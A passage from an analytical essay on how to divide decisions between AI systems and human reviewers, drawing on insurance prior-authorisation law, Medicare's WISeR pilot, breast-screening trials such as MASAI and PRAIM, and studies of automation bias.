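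expected cost of the AI's errors > expected cost of the person's errors + cost of the person's time.

All three costs are specific to the case, so the rule can differ from referring the cases where the AI is unsure. Suppose the AI judges 60% of blurred photographs correctly and the inspector judges 55% correctly. A rule based on the AI's confidence would send her the blurred photographs and make the results worse. Now suppose the AI is right on 90% of welds in an unusual alloy and she is right on 99%. The AI might keep those welds under the confidence rule, while a model that had learned to defer would hand them over if a mistake were serious enough to justify her time.

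Madras and colleagues found that such a model could improve the accuracy or fairness of the whole system even when the people it worked with were inconsistent or biased. But no rule for handing cases over can catch the 60 faults that both readers miss.

The method needs a large number of past cases that record both the person's own answer and the correct one, and many inspection bodies do not have these. The model also learns the strengths of particular people, so if the alloy specialist retires, it will keep sending unusual alloys to her replacement. And, as Dekker and Woods would expect, the training data may no longer describe someone who now sees only hard cases.

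Under this method, the AI also chooses whether it or a person decides each case. An organisation can accept that under the weak version of the proposal if people set the costs, but the strong version rules it out. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) rejects such escalation for urban planning, where decisions have legal and social consequences. Its system assists planners, who remain the primary actors throughout.

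### What a person in the loop can change

That paper on city planning uses "human-in-the-loop" for an AI that works alone and escalates exceptions, while other writers use it for a person who approves everything. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) criticizes the term for covering very different arrangements, and separates a person who is part of the chain that produces a decision from one who oversees it.

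*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a more exact classification, taken from the theory of computation. It treats the whole process as a program that can pause and consult an *oracle*, an outside source of answers, which here is a person. A question to the person is "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. The person may also stop the program, which then produces no output, but the power to stop doesn't make a question real.

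| Type | What the person can do | Computational equivalent | Route-planning example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the program finish or stop it | A total function, fixed without the person | Accept or reject one route |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real question, which becomes the output | A many-one reduction | Choose among several routes |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real questions, with no fixed limit | A Turing reduction | Shape the journey from the start |

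Most of the six arrangements involve at most endpoint action, in which a person gives the answer after the AI has finished its work. When a case is released unread, no person takes part in deciding it.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because each real question gives the person some insight into what the machine is doing and a chance to change its course. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not measure error rates. They also accept that long interaction tires people, and that many small questions can hide how little the answers affect the result. Asking five questions about each of 100,000 items would require half a million answers, so a checking organisation could more sensibly keep involved interaction for the 6,900 disagreements.

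The formal difference between asking one question and asking many is also smaller in practice than it looks. In the route example, one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) routes could in principle replace the 20 yes-or-no questions. Nobody could use a list that long, so the benefit of asking 20 questions comes more from human limits than from computational power.

Trivial monitoring has failed badly in practice. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the United States. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but misclassified her, and it warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The driver had been looking down for most of that time, after 19 minutes with nothing to do. She had the power to stop the car, but using it required constant attention, and the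 warning came too late to make up for her inattention.

An arrangement can also change from one type to another. The German credit bureau SCHUFA supplied scores to lenders, who made the final decision, so the design was an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues explain that the court treated it as trivial monitoring.

Stopping a check leaves the case without a verdict. Unlike stopping a car, which usually makes it safer, this can cause harm, depending on who is waiting. An uncertified lift can stay closed for a week, but a patient waiting for approval for an operation may get worse.

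### Letting AI approve but not refuse

American health insurers often require a doctor to get approval before giving a treatment, a step called prior authorisation. A reviewer checks whether the treatment is medically necessary. Here a "faulty" item is a request for unnecessary treatment, and a false alarm is a refusal of treatment the patient needs.

If the AI from the example could approve requests but not refuse them, it would approve 95,514 at once and send 4,486 to a clinician. A request would be refused only if both the AI and the clinician flagged it. The results would therefore match those of the "both" rule, but clinicians would read less than 5% of the requests. Insurers would pay for 192 unnecessary treatments, or 150 if the AI's and clinician's misses overlap, and refuse 119 necessary ones. This arrangement is attractive if a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wasted payment.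 If false alarms overlap as well, there could be 1,491 wrongful refusals, so the protection against them depends on the clinician noticing things the AI did not.

The same rule would be dangerous for welds, where approving a bad one is the worse error. An organisation could reverse the rule by letting the AI refuse welds on its own but requiring a person to make every approval. The reversed rule produces the same 18 or 60 misses as the "either" rule, but people have to read 95,514 items.

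California's SB 1120 favors patients by restricting refusals of care more tightly than approvals. Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing by Kansas legislative researchers. Even before SB 1120, California allowed only a competent clinician to refuse a request on those grounds, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. The amended section still refers to approvals by a plan's "personnel" in general.

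The law is less clear than its summaries suggest about whether an AI may approve a request by itself. The sentence after the ban reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician, and an approval is arguably such a determination. The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), repeats both sentences without settling the question. Insurers' associations had opposed the bill unless legislators removed the clinician's final approval.

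Seven more states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Most of these laws focus on refusals, but their wording differs. Washington allows only licensed professionals to refuse a request on grounds of medical necessity. Iowa lets AI do the initial review but forbids its use as the "sole basis" for a refusal, delay or downgrade, and a qualified reviewer must make the final decision. Without the reviewer requirement, an insurer could satisfy a "sole basis" rule by adding almost any other reason to the AI's.

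### Refusals and delays in Medicare's WISeR programme

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) is a pilot in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that the pilot runs in six states from January 2026 to December 2031. Private companies, which may use AI, review requests for more than a dozen procedures. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a clinician must review every denial. But the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim.

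CMS does not think this encourages wrongful denials. DLA Piper (2026) reports that, according to CMS, companies have an incentive to get each determination right the first time. CMS also says it will monitor denials, reduce payments for poor performance and, if necessary, remove a company. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal.

Losing the payment when a denial is overturned is a weak deterrent by itself. If a company earns $100 from each denial and patients get one in five wrongful denials overturned, it still earns an average of $80 per wrongful denial, before any other penalty. The company would stop earning money from wrongful denials only if patients got all of them overturned, so CMS has to rely on its monitoring.

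Many of the recorded problems so far are delays. In February 2026 CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to issue an initial decision within three. CMS told Zyter, the Arizona contractor, that the company had sent no decision letters. The companies mostly blamed a rushed start, and Zyter said its technical problems had not affected clinical review. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, procedures that used to be finished in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

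The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the records by suing CMS. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm. Hanson is more cautious about the letters to the contractors, which do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care or separate the AI's mistakes from those of an ordinary new bureaucracy.

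Even so, a rule about who may refuse a request doesn't help a patient whose request gets no answer. SB 1120 handles this better because it also forbids the AI to delay care, and the section it amends gives insurers five business days for an ordinary decision and at most 72 hours for an urgent one. A rule that covers only refusals needs a deadline, and somebody has to decide what happens when it passes. Automatic approval would protect the patient, while automatic refusal would deny requests simply because reviewers ran out of time.

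In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to end the programme. WISeR was still running in November under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December.

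### Letting AI decide alone

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, as the first AI system to screen for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. If the images are good enough, the system reports either that the patient has more than mild retinal disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the result is negative and the patient should return in 12 months.

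The AI decides alone only when the result is negative. A specialist examines the patients it refers before anyone treats them, so a person checks for false alarms without the patient having to appeal. No one checks a false negative in this way, but the patient should have another test a year later. This works tolerably well because the disease usually develops slowly. Yearly checks would not be enough for a lift with a fraying cable, which could fail before the next one.

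An evaluation also has to compare the system with what would happen without it. Suppose inspectors have time to read only half of the 100,000 items. They miss 60 of the 300 faults in the half they read and all 300 in the other half, a total of 360. The AI alone misses 90 of the 600. Similarly, many people with diabetes skip their yearly visit to a specialist, and an AI somewhat worse than a specialist could still prevent a good deal of blindness among them.

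When appeals are the only human check, they correct false alarms but add misses. In the example, the AI rejects 4,486 items. Suppose half of the owners appeal, whether or not their items are sound, and the inspector hears the 2,243 appeals with her usual accuracy. She reverses about 1,928 false alarms, leaving 2,048. But she also releases 51 faulty items the AI had correctly rejected, so misses rise from 90 to 141. (With overlapping errors, they rise to 120.) Appeals also don't help people who could appeal but do not, which is especially a problem if they are the ones with the least time or money.

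### Letting AI produce and people verify

The proposal has AI check what people have made or decided. Many offices now do the opposite, having an AI draft a report and a person check it. In *HAIF*, a proposed framework for managing teams of people and AI, Bara (2026) points out that an AI can write a 20-page report in seconds, while checking it can take hours. Organisations bring in AI to relieve their most skilled people, but the checking needs those same people's skills. Bara also argues that AI drafts get less scrutiny than they should because they look polished. The framework requires a named human owner for every AI output, but nobody has yet tested the framework in the field.

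Suppose an AI writes 1,000 inspection reports a day and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take 83 hours a day, or about ten inspectors doing nothing else. If there are only three, they will sign most of the reports unread or let them pile up.

Inspectors in this position are also checking a report when they should be checking the weld it describes. A report can be consistent and well written but wrong about the weld, and an inspector couldn't tell by reading it. Each inspector needs the photographs and measurements, and sometimes has to visit the site.

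The reversed arrangement makes more sense where checking a result takes far less work than producing it. The extreme case is the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean's kernel can check automatically, but inspection reports have no equivalent. A second AI could compare each report with the photographs and send discrepancies to a person, which would bring the work closer to the proposal again. Before relying on the second AI, the organisation should test it on planted errors of the kinds the first AI tends to make.

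## Comparing human, AI and joint performance in trials

The error rates in those examples were hypothetical. Before an organisation chooses an arrangement for real work, it has to measure how well people do without the AI, how well the AI does without people, and how well they do together under the rule the organisation plans to use.

A trial's result is easy to misread if it lacks a figure for people alone, the AI alone or the two together. If people find 74 of 100 faults alone and 80 with an AI, but the AI alone finds 90, then people with the AI do better than people alone but find ten fewer faults than the AI would by itself. A comparison without an AI-alone figure can't show that shortfall. The best-known trial in breast screening has no AI-alone figure.

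### What counts as the right answer

Measuring how often an AI agrees with experts is the quickest way to score it, but no AI can beat the experts on such a test. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the experts find 80 of them. An AI finds 75 of those 80, plus 10 that the experts missed, for a total of 85. Scored against the experts, its sensitivity is 75 out of 80, or about 94%, and the 10 extra cancers count as false alarms.

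It is better for a trial to wait and see who turns out to have the disease. In breast screening, a biopsy settles most suspicious cases within weeks, but the evidence takes longer for women who get a clear result. Some of them develop *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the next screening. A trial that ends before these cancers appear will leave out many of the cancers that screening missed.

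Old images with known outcomes are cheaper to study, but if the AI flags a woman whom the radiologists cleared at the time, it may be impossible to tell whether the AI was right, because nobody did a biopsy. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The estimate is encouraging, but it can't show how radiologists would have behaved if they had worked with the AI.

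Ideally, a trial would test every arrangement on the same cases. This is possible when the AI and the readers work separately, but not when the AI gives advice, because a radiologist can't read an image with the advice and then forget it. In that case, researchers have to assign women to the arrangements at random, so that the groups are alike on average.

### Sweden's MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to one of two arrangements between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 before any radiologist read it. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*:

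- One radiologist read images with scores from 1 to 9.
- Two radiologists read images with a score of 10.
- The system gave the top 1% or so an extra warning, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to display only after their own reading. They could send difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. People always decided whether to recall a woman, while the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read her images. About 92% of the women in the AI group had their images read by one radiologist.

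Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added data on interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of these cancers.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
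| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 76 more cancers in it with only seven more false alarms. In the invented example, the cautious reader raised about 30 more false alarms for each extra cancer found. In this trial that ratio was close to zero, so almost anyone would accept the extra false alarms, however they weigh them against missed cancers.

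The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI-supported group, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the new arrangement passed narrowly. The trial gives good evidence that interval cancers did not rise much, but not that they fell, so the result is less clear than Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", suggests. The 20% limit is also a value judgement about how much extra risk is tolerable in return for less work.

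The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which is 338 out of 420 for the AI-supported group and 262 out of 355 for the other group. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so the 65 extra cancers in the AI-supported group need explaining.

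Chance may explain part of the difference. Some of the extra cancers are probably ones that the AI helped doctors find early and that will appear in the other group at a later screening. Others may be tumours that would never have harmed the woman. The sensitivity formula counts both as successes. Hernström and colleagues found a reassuring lack of increase in the least aggressive type of *in situ* cancer (cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue), but among invasive cancers the biggest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds should help to settle the question, because if the AI led to earlier detection, fewer cancers should appear in the AI group in those rounds.

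The trial also has no AI-alone figure, because the AI didn't analyse the other group's images. Hernström and colleagues point out that radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whose images carried the extra warning, and take this as a sign of how important it is for radiologists to make the final decision. The radiologists did prevent many recalls, but this doesn't show how an AI would have compared with them if its threshold had been chosen for deciding recalls instead of for sorting.

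All of this evidence comes from one region with a low recall rate, one make of X-ray machine and version 1.7.0 of one AI system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that the newer version of a commercial model gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. The same routing rule would therefore send different women to a second reader depending on the version used.

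### A trial with an AI-alone figure

ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish trial with 55,581 women, came closer to comparing all the arrangements on the same images. Two radiologists and an AI judged each mammogram, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (confidence interval from no difference to 9% more). The AI alone found 2% fewer than the two radiologists (from 7% fewer to 4% more).

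The AI alone was about as good as two radiologists, and adding one radiologist to it may have helped slightly. But "AI alone" still involved radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that images the AI scored above a set level went to a consensus meeting, where radiologists discussed them. The AI could clear a woman without a person, but it couldn't recall her. This is the arrangement in which an AI may approve a case and only a person may refuse one.

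The review also calculates an average across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions. That advice seems right, since an average over different divisions of authority doesn't describe any of them.

### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), was much larger but was not a randomised trial. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where two radiologists read every mammogram. Each radiologist chose, image by image, whether to use viewing software with built-in AI. The AI tagged 56.7% of the images "normal". As a safety net, it also showed a warning when a radiologist cleared one of the 1.5% of images it rated most suspicious.

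Radiologists could choose which program to read images in, and this caused a problem the researchers had not expected. The work list showed the "normal" tags before anyone opened an image. Some radiologists read the images tagged normal in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI software could not at first enlarge all four views together. The AI-supported group therefore received too many easy images, a distortion that Eisemann and colleagues call severe.

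They corrected for it by giving the most weight to images that were about as likely to be in either group, given the pair of radiologists and the AI's tag. The correction matters a great deal:

| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

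AI support seems to go with many more recalls before the adjustment and slightly fewer after it. Eisemann and colleagues got similar answers with several other methods, which is a good sign, but a statistical model can correct only for differences that its makers know about. Random assignment avoids this weakness, so MASAI is the better evidence that AI support finds more cancers without more false alarms. PRAIM adds evidence that similar results are possible with 119 radiologists and five makes of machine.

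PRAIM's follow-up was too short to count interval cancers. More than half of the increase in detected cancers was *in situ*, so finding harmless tumours is a greater worry than in MASAI. Several of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the AI.

Its most useful figures for dividing authority concern the images that the AI tagged normal. Radiologists still read all 154,891 of these in the AI-supported group. They recalled 1,905 of the women, of whom 20 had cancer, or about 94 false alarms for each cancer found. The inspector who considered a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm would stop having radiologists read these images. Her colleague, who put the ratio at 99 to 1, would narrowly favour continuing if the radiologists' time cost nothing.

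Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images that the AI marked normal, which were more than half of the total. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything. Recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI. On these figures, having radiologists read the images marked normal added very little.

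The figure of 20 cancers may be lower than what careful radiologists would have found. Without AI support, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 images that the AI had tagged normal without showing them the tag, or about one in 4,300. With AI support, they found about one in 7,700. The numbers are small and the groups were not random, so the difference may mean nothing. But it is what we would expect if seeing the tag made radiologists less careful, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on images tagged normal, against 30 on untagged ones.

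The safety net showed radiologists 2,233 warnings. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156, or 52%. They may have spared more than a thousand women needless tests, or they may have dismissed some real cancers. Only follow-up can show whether the rejections were correct, and this applies to any override rate.

### The UK's EDITH trial

In November 2026 the UK began a trial called Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women will receive invitations. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives the cost as £10 million over three years.

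The trial's entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), describes three groups. The researchers randomly assign whole clinic days to these groups.

| Group | Who reads the image | What the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | Two people | Nothing |
| AI as second reader | One person, then the AI | It gives the second opinion on recall |
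| AI triage | One person if the AI rates cancer unlikely, otherwise two | How many people read the image, and whether it must go to arbitration |

If the readers disagree about a recall, the case goes to arbitration, where a third expert or a panel of people decides. In the triage group, images with a very high AI score always go to arbitration, even if both readers would have cleared them. The AI can therefore trigger another human review, but it can't recall a woman itself.

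The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that at least two human experts will make "final decisions about cancer detection". This can't apply to every clear result, because in the triage group one reader can clear a woman with a low score without anyone else seeing her images. In both new groups, the decision that moves to the AI is whether a second person needs to look at the images of a woman whom the first has cleared.

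The researchers will count one extra cancer found per 1,000 women as clinically meaningful, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. They set the recall limit after consulting patient and public representatives, which is a good example of people deciding on a trade-off before the results arrive. If a new arrangement only just met both conditions, one of the two extra recalls would find the extra cancer, leaving about one extra false alarm per extra cancer found.

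Zhang (2026), writing for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports that the health service will change its procedure only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current method. The main analysis will come at the end of the four-year trial, and an analysis that includes interval cancers will follow later. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

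At least one person reads every image in every group, so the trial can't directly measure what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring ones. A smaller study near the end will run the competing AI systems on stored mammograms from the trial. It should give figures for AI alone, with the usual limits of using old images.

### Experiments in which people had the last word

Before these trials had results, most of the evidence on joint performance came from smaller experiments. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 of them, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The shortfall was about 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

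Results differed between experiments. In one that involved spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the pair 69%. In another that involved identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the pair 90%. Across the whole collection, pairs tended to beat both partners when the person was stronger than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

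In nearly all of these experiments, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, which is the strong version of the proposal when an AI advises. AI systems have improved enormously since 2023, so the experiments are partly out of date. If the pattern still holds, that improvement weakens the case for the strong version, because the person is now the stronger partner on fewer tasks.

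Results also varied by type of task. In a *decision* task, people choose among fixed options, such as whether a review is real or fake, and in a *creation* task they produce something open-ended, such as a piece of writing. On average, pairing people with AI led to a loss on decision tasks and a slight gain on creation tasks. The difference between the two was significant, but only about a tenth of the results concerned creation, too few to rule out that the true gain there is zero. A plausible reason for the difference is that a writer can improve parts of the AI's draft, while someone answering a yes-or-no question can only accept or replace the AI's answer. Checking work consists mostly of decisions, though drafting a standard is closer to creation.

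*Generative AI and Creativity*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Niklas Holzner, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel, found that people using generative AI did better on creative tasks than people without it, but their ideas were less varied. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky studied decisions in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy they found let the AI decide when it was confident and left the other cases to people. Showing people the AI's prediction for those cases added almost nothing.

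ScreenTrustCAD suggests a way to keep radiologists from wrongly trusting or distrusting AI. In that trial, the radiologist and the AI judged separately and a rule combined their answers, so the radiologist never had to decide whether to trust the AI.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

Agarwal and Moehring had earlier studied the same question with Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history made their assessments more accurate, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

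The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with those calculated using Bayes' theorem. They found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. Radiologists also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a person or the AI alone, and rarely to a person with the AI's help. Their experiment is limited because the "right answers" came from a panel of experienced radiologists, not from what later happened to the patients. It also used older AI and radiologists who were new to the tool. The conclusion doesn't apply everywhere, since MASAI's readers did well with AI support, but it does mean that an organisation can't assume good AI advice will lead to good decisions.

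### Microsoft's diagnostic study

The gap between AI and people is wider in some newer studies. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests until they were ready to diagnose. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

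The second pair of figures matters more for ordinary practice, because few patients have an illness unusual enough to be written up in a medical journal, and a generalist would normally refer those who do to a specialist. The lead of 33 percentage points on more typical emergencies is harder to dismiss.

Simulated cases leave out parts of real practice. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint on an earlier version of the system, explains that a language model held the file for each journal case and released a finding only when asked. If someone ordered a test that the real patient had never had, the model made up a plausible result. Nobody had to notice that a patient looked grey, coax a history out of someone frightened or confused, or examine a painful abdomen. Because the journal's cases all involved a real disease, they could not show how often the system would diagnose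 an illness in a healthy person.

That last omission matters most for checking work. Fewer than 1% of the women in the breast screening trials had a cancer that screening found, so an AI's usefulness there depends heavily on how it handles healthy people. The trials measured this, which was not possible with the journal cases.

The headline figures also compare the AI with physicians working separately, so they don't show what would happen if a hospital required a physician to approve the AI's diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), by Ethan Goh and colleagues, is a small and rather old study that gives some indication. Fifty physicians worked on written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so giving physicians access to it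 yielded little of that advantage.

### When a compulsory human verdict costs accuracy

A person who can overrule an AI changes the result only where the two disagree. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a human reviewer overrules it in 12, correctly in four and wrongly in eight. Together they are right in 86. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the reviewer improves the result only when more than half of her overrides are right. This gets harder as the AI gets better, because there are fewer errors for her to find.

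A rule that a person must decide every case can therefore cause mistakes, and in medicine those mistakes injure people. In *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026), the surgeon Robin Blackstone argues that when a medical board requires AI to assist and a human to decide, "the arrangement with more missed cancers becomes the required one". Her evidence is the MASAI trial, which doesn't quite support her. Radiologists made every recall decision in that trial, so the better arrangement was one in which AI assisted and a human decided. MASAI is a good argument against requiring two human readers, but it didn't test having no human reader.

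Better evidence for her conclusion comes from PRAIM, where radiologists found few cancers and raised many false alarms on the images the AI had labelled normal, and from ScreenTrustCAD, where the AI did about as well as two radiologists at choosing which women to discuss. Together these results are fairly strong evidence for letting an AI clear the lowest-risk mammograms, but interval-cancer results are still needed from screening in which nobody reads those mammograms. The results don't support letting an AI recall women by itself, because none of these trials tested that.

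Defenders of the human verdict can fairly answer that a trial's average may not cover odd cases, such as a woman with scar tissue from an unusual operation or a fault in a new X-ray machine. But if reviewers are valuable because they catch odd cases, a trial that includes enough of them should show it. The reviewers at the packaging site had an odd case in front of them for months, apparently without catching it.

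They can also say that a human verdict is worth some loss of accuracy, because a person can answer for it or because the people affected are entitled to one. That may be right for the IAEA's Board. But an organisation that takes this view should state how much accuracy it is giving up. If the reviewer in the example causes four more errors in every 100 cases, somebody should be willing to defend those errors to the people affected.

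The accuracy argument is a serious problem for the strong version of the proposal but barely affects the weak one, because an AI that clears mammograms alone can still use a threshold that people chose. Intermediate versions are also possible. A physician can accept the AI's finding that a lump is 90% likely to be malignant and still decide with the patient, who is 88 and frail, not to operate. Her decision does not reduce diagnostic accuracy, because she has not changed the diagnosis. Accuracy falls if she replaces the 90% with a worse estimate of her own. A rule could leave the treatment decision to her but require new evidence, such as an examination or an older scan, before she alters the finding.

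## Keeping the human reviewer's judgement independent

When an organisation requires a human verdict, the reviewer improves accuracy only by disagreeing with the AI when it is wrong. Giving her the right to disagree doesn't ensure that she will, and the AI can in effect make the verdict she signs. This happens when she starts from the AI's answer and never moves far from it, looks less carefully because faults are rare, has too little time to look, or has lost the skill to judge what she sees. It also happens when the AI has chosen the evidence in front of her.

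### An answer already on the screen

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this with wrong answers. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

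| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment had no readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 60% correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and right ones raised it by about 20. The AI's error rate, 12 in 40, was also far higher than a good product's, but I don't expect a better product to remove the effect, because its users would see fewer mistakes and have less reason to doubt it.

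Experience gave more protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 cases with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers chose it in 19 of 30 both times. This is encouraging, but the study had only nine readers.

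A wrong AI answer can also change where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The radiologists looked at the cancer less often and for less time. Telling radiologists to think harder about the AI's answer may not help if they never looked at the right part of the image.

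### Explanations and one-sided arguments

Reviewers may find an AI's answer easier to question if the AI gives its reasons. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this with 228 people who screened 48 entries to a competition for ideas in global health. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the screeners were experts and 156 were not. One group worked without AI, another saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

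Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. Both AI groups screened better than people alone, so following the AI was reasonable. But adding rationales increased agreement without improving the screening further. Agreement was highest when rationales were persuasive or consistent across criteria. Neither quality shows that a rationale is true, so a rationale helps a reviewer check a case only if she compares it with the case itself.

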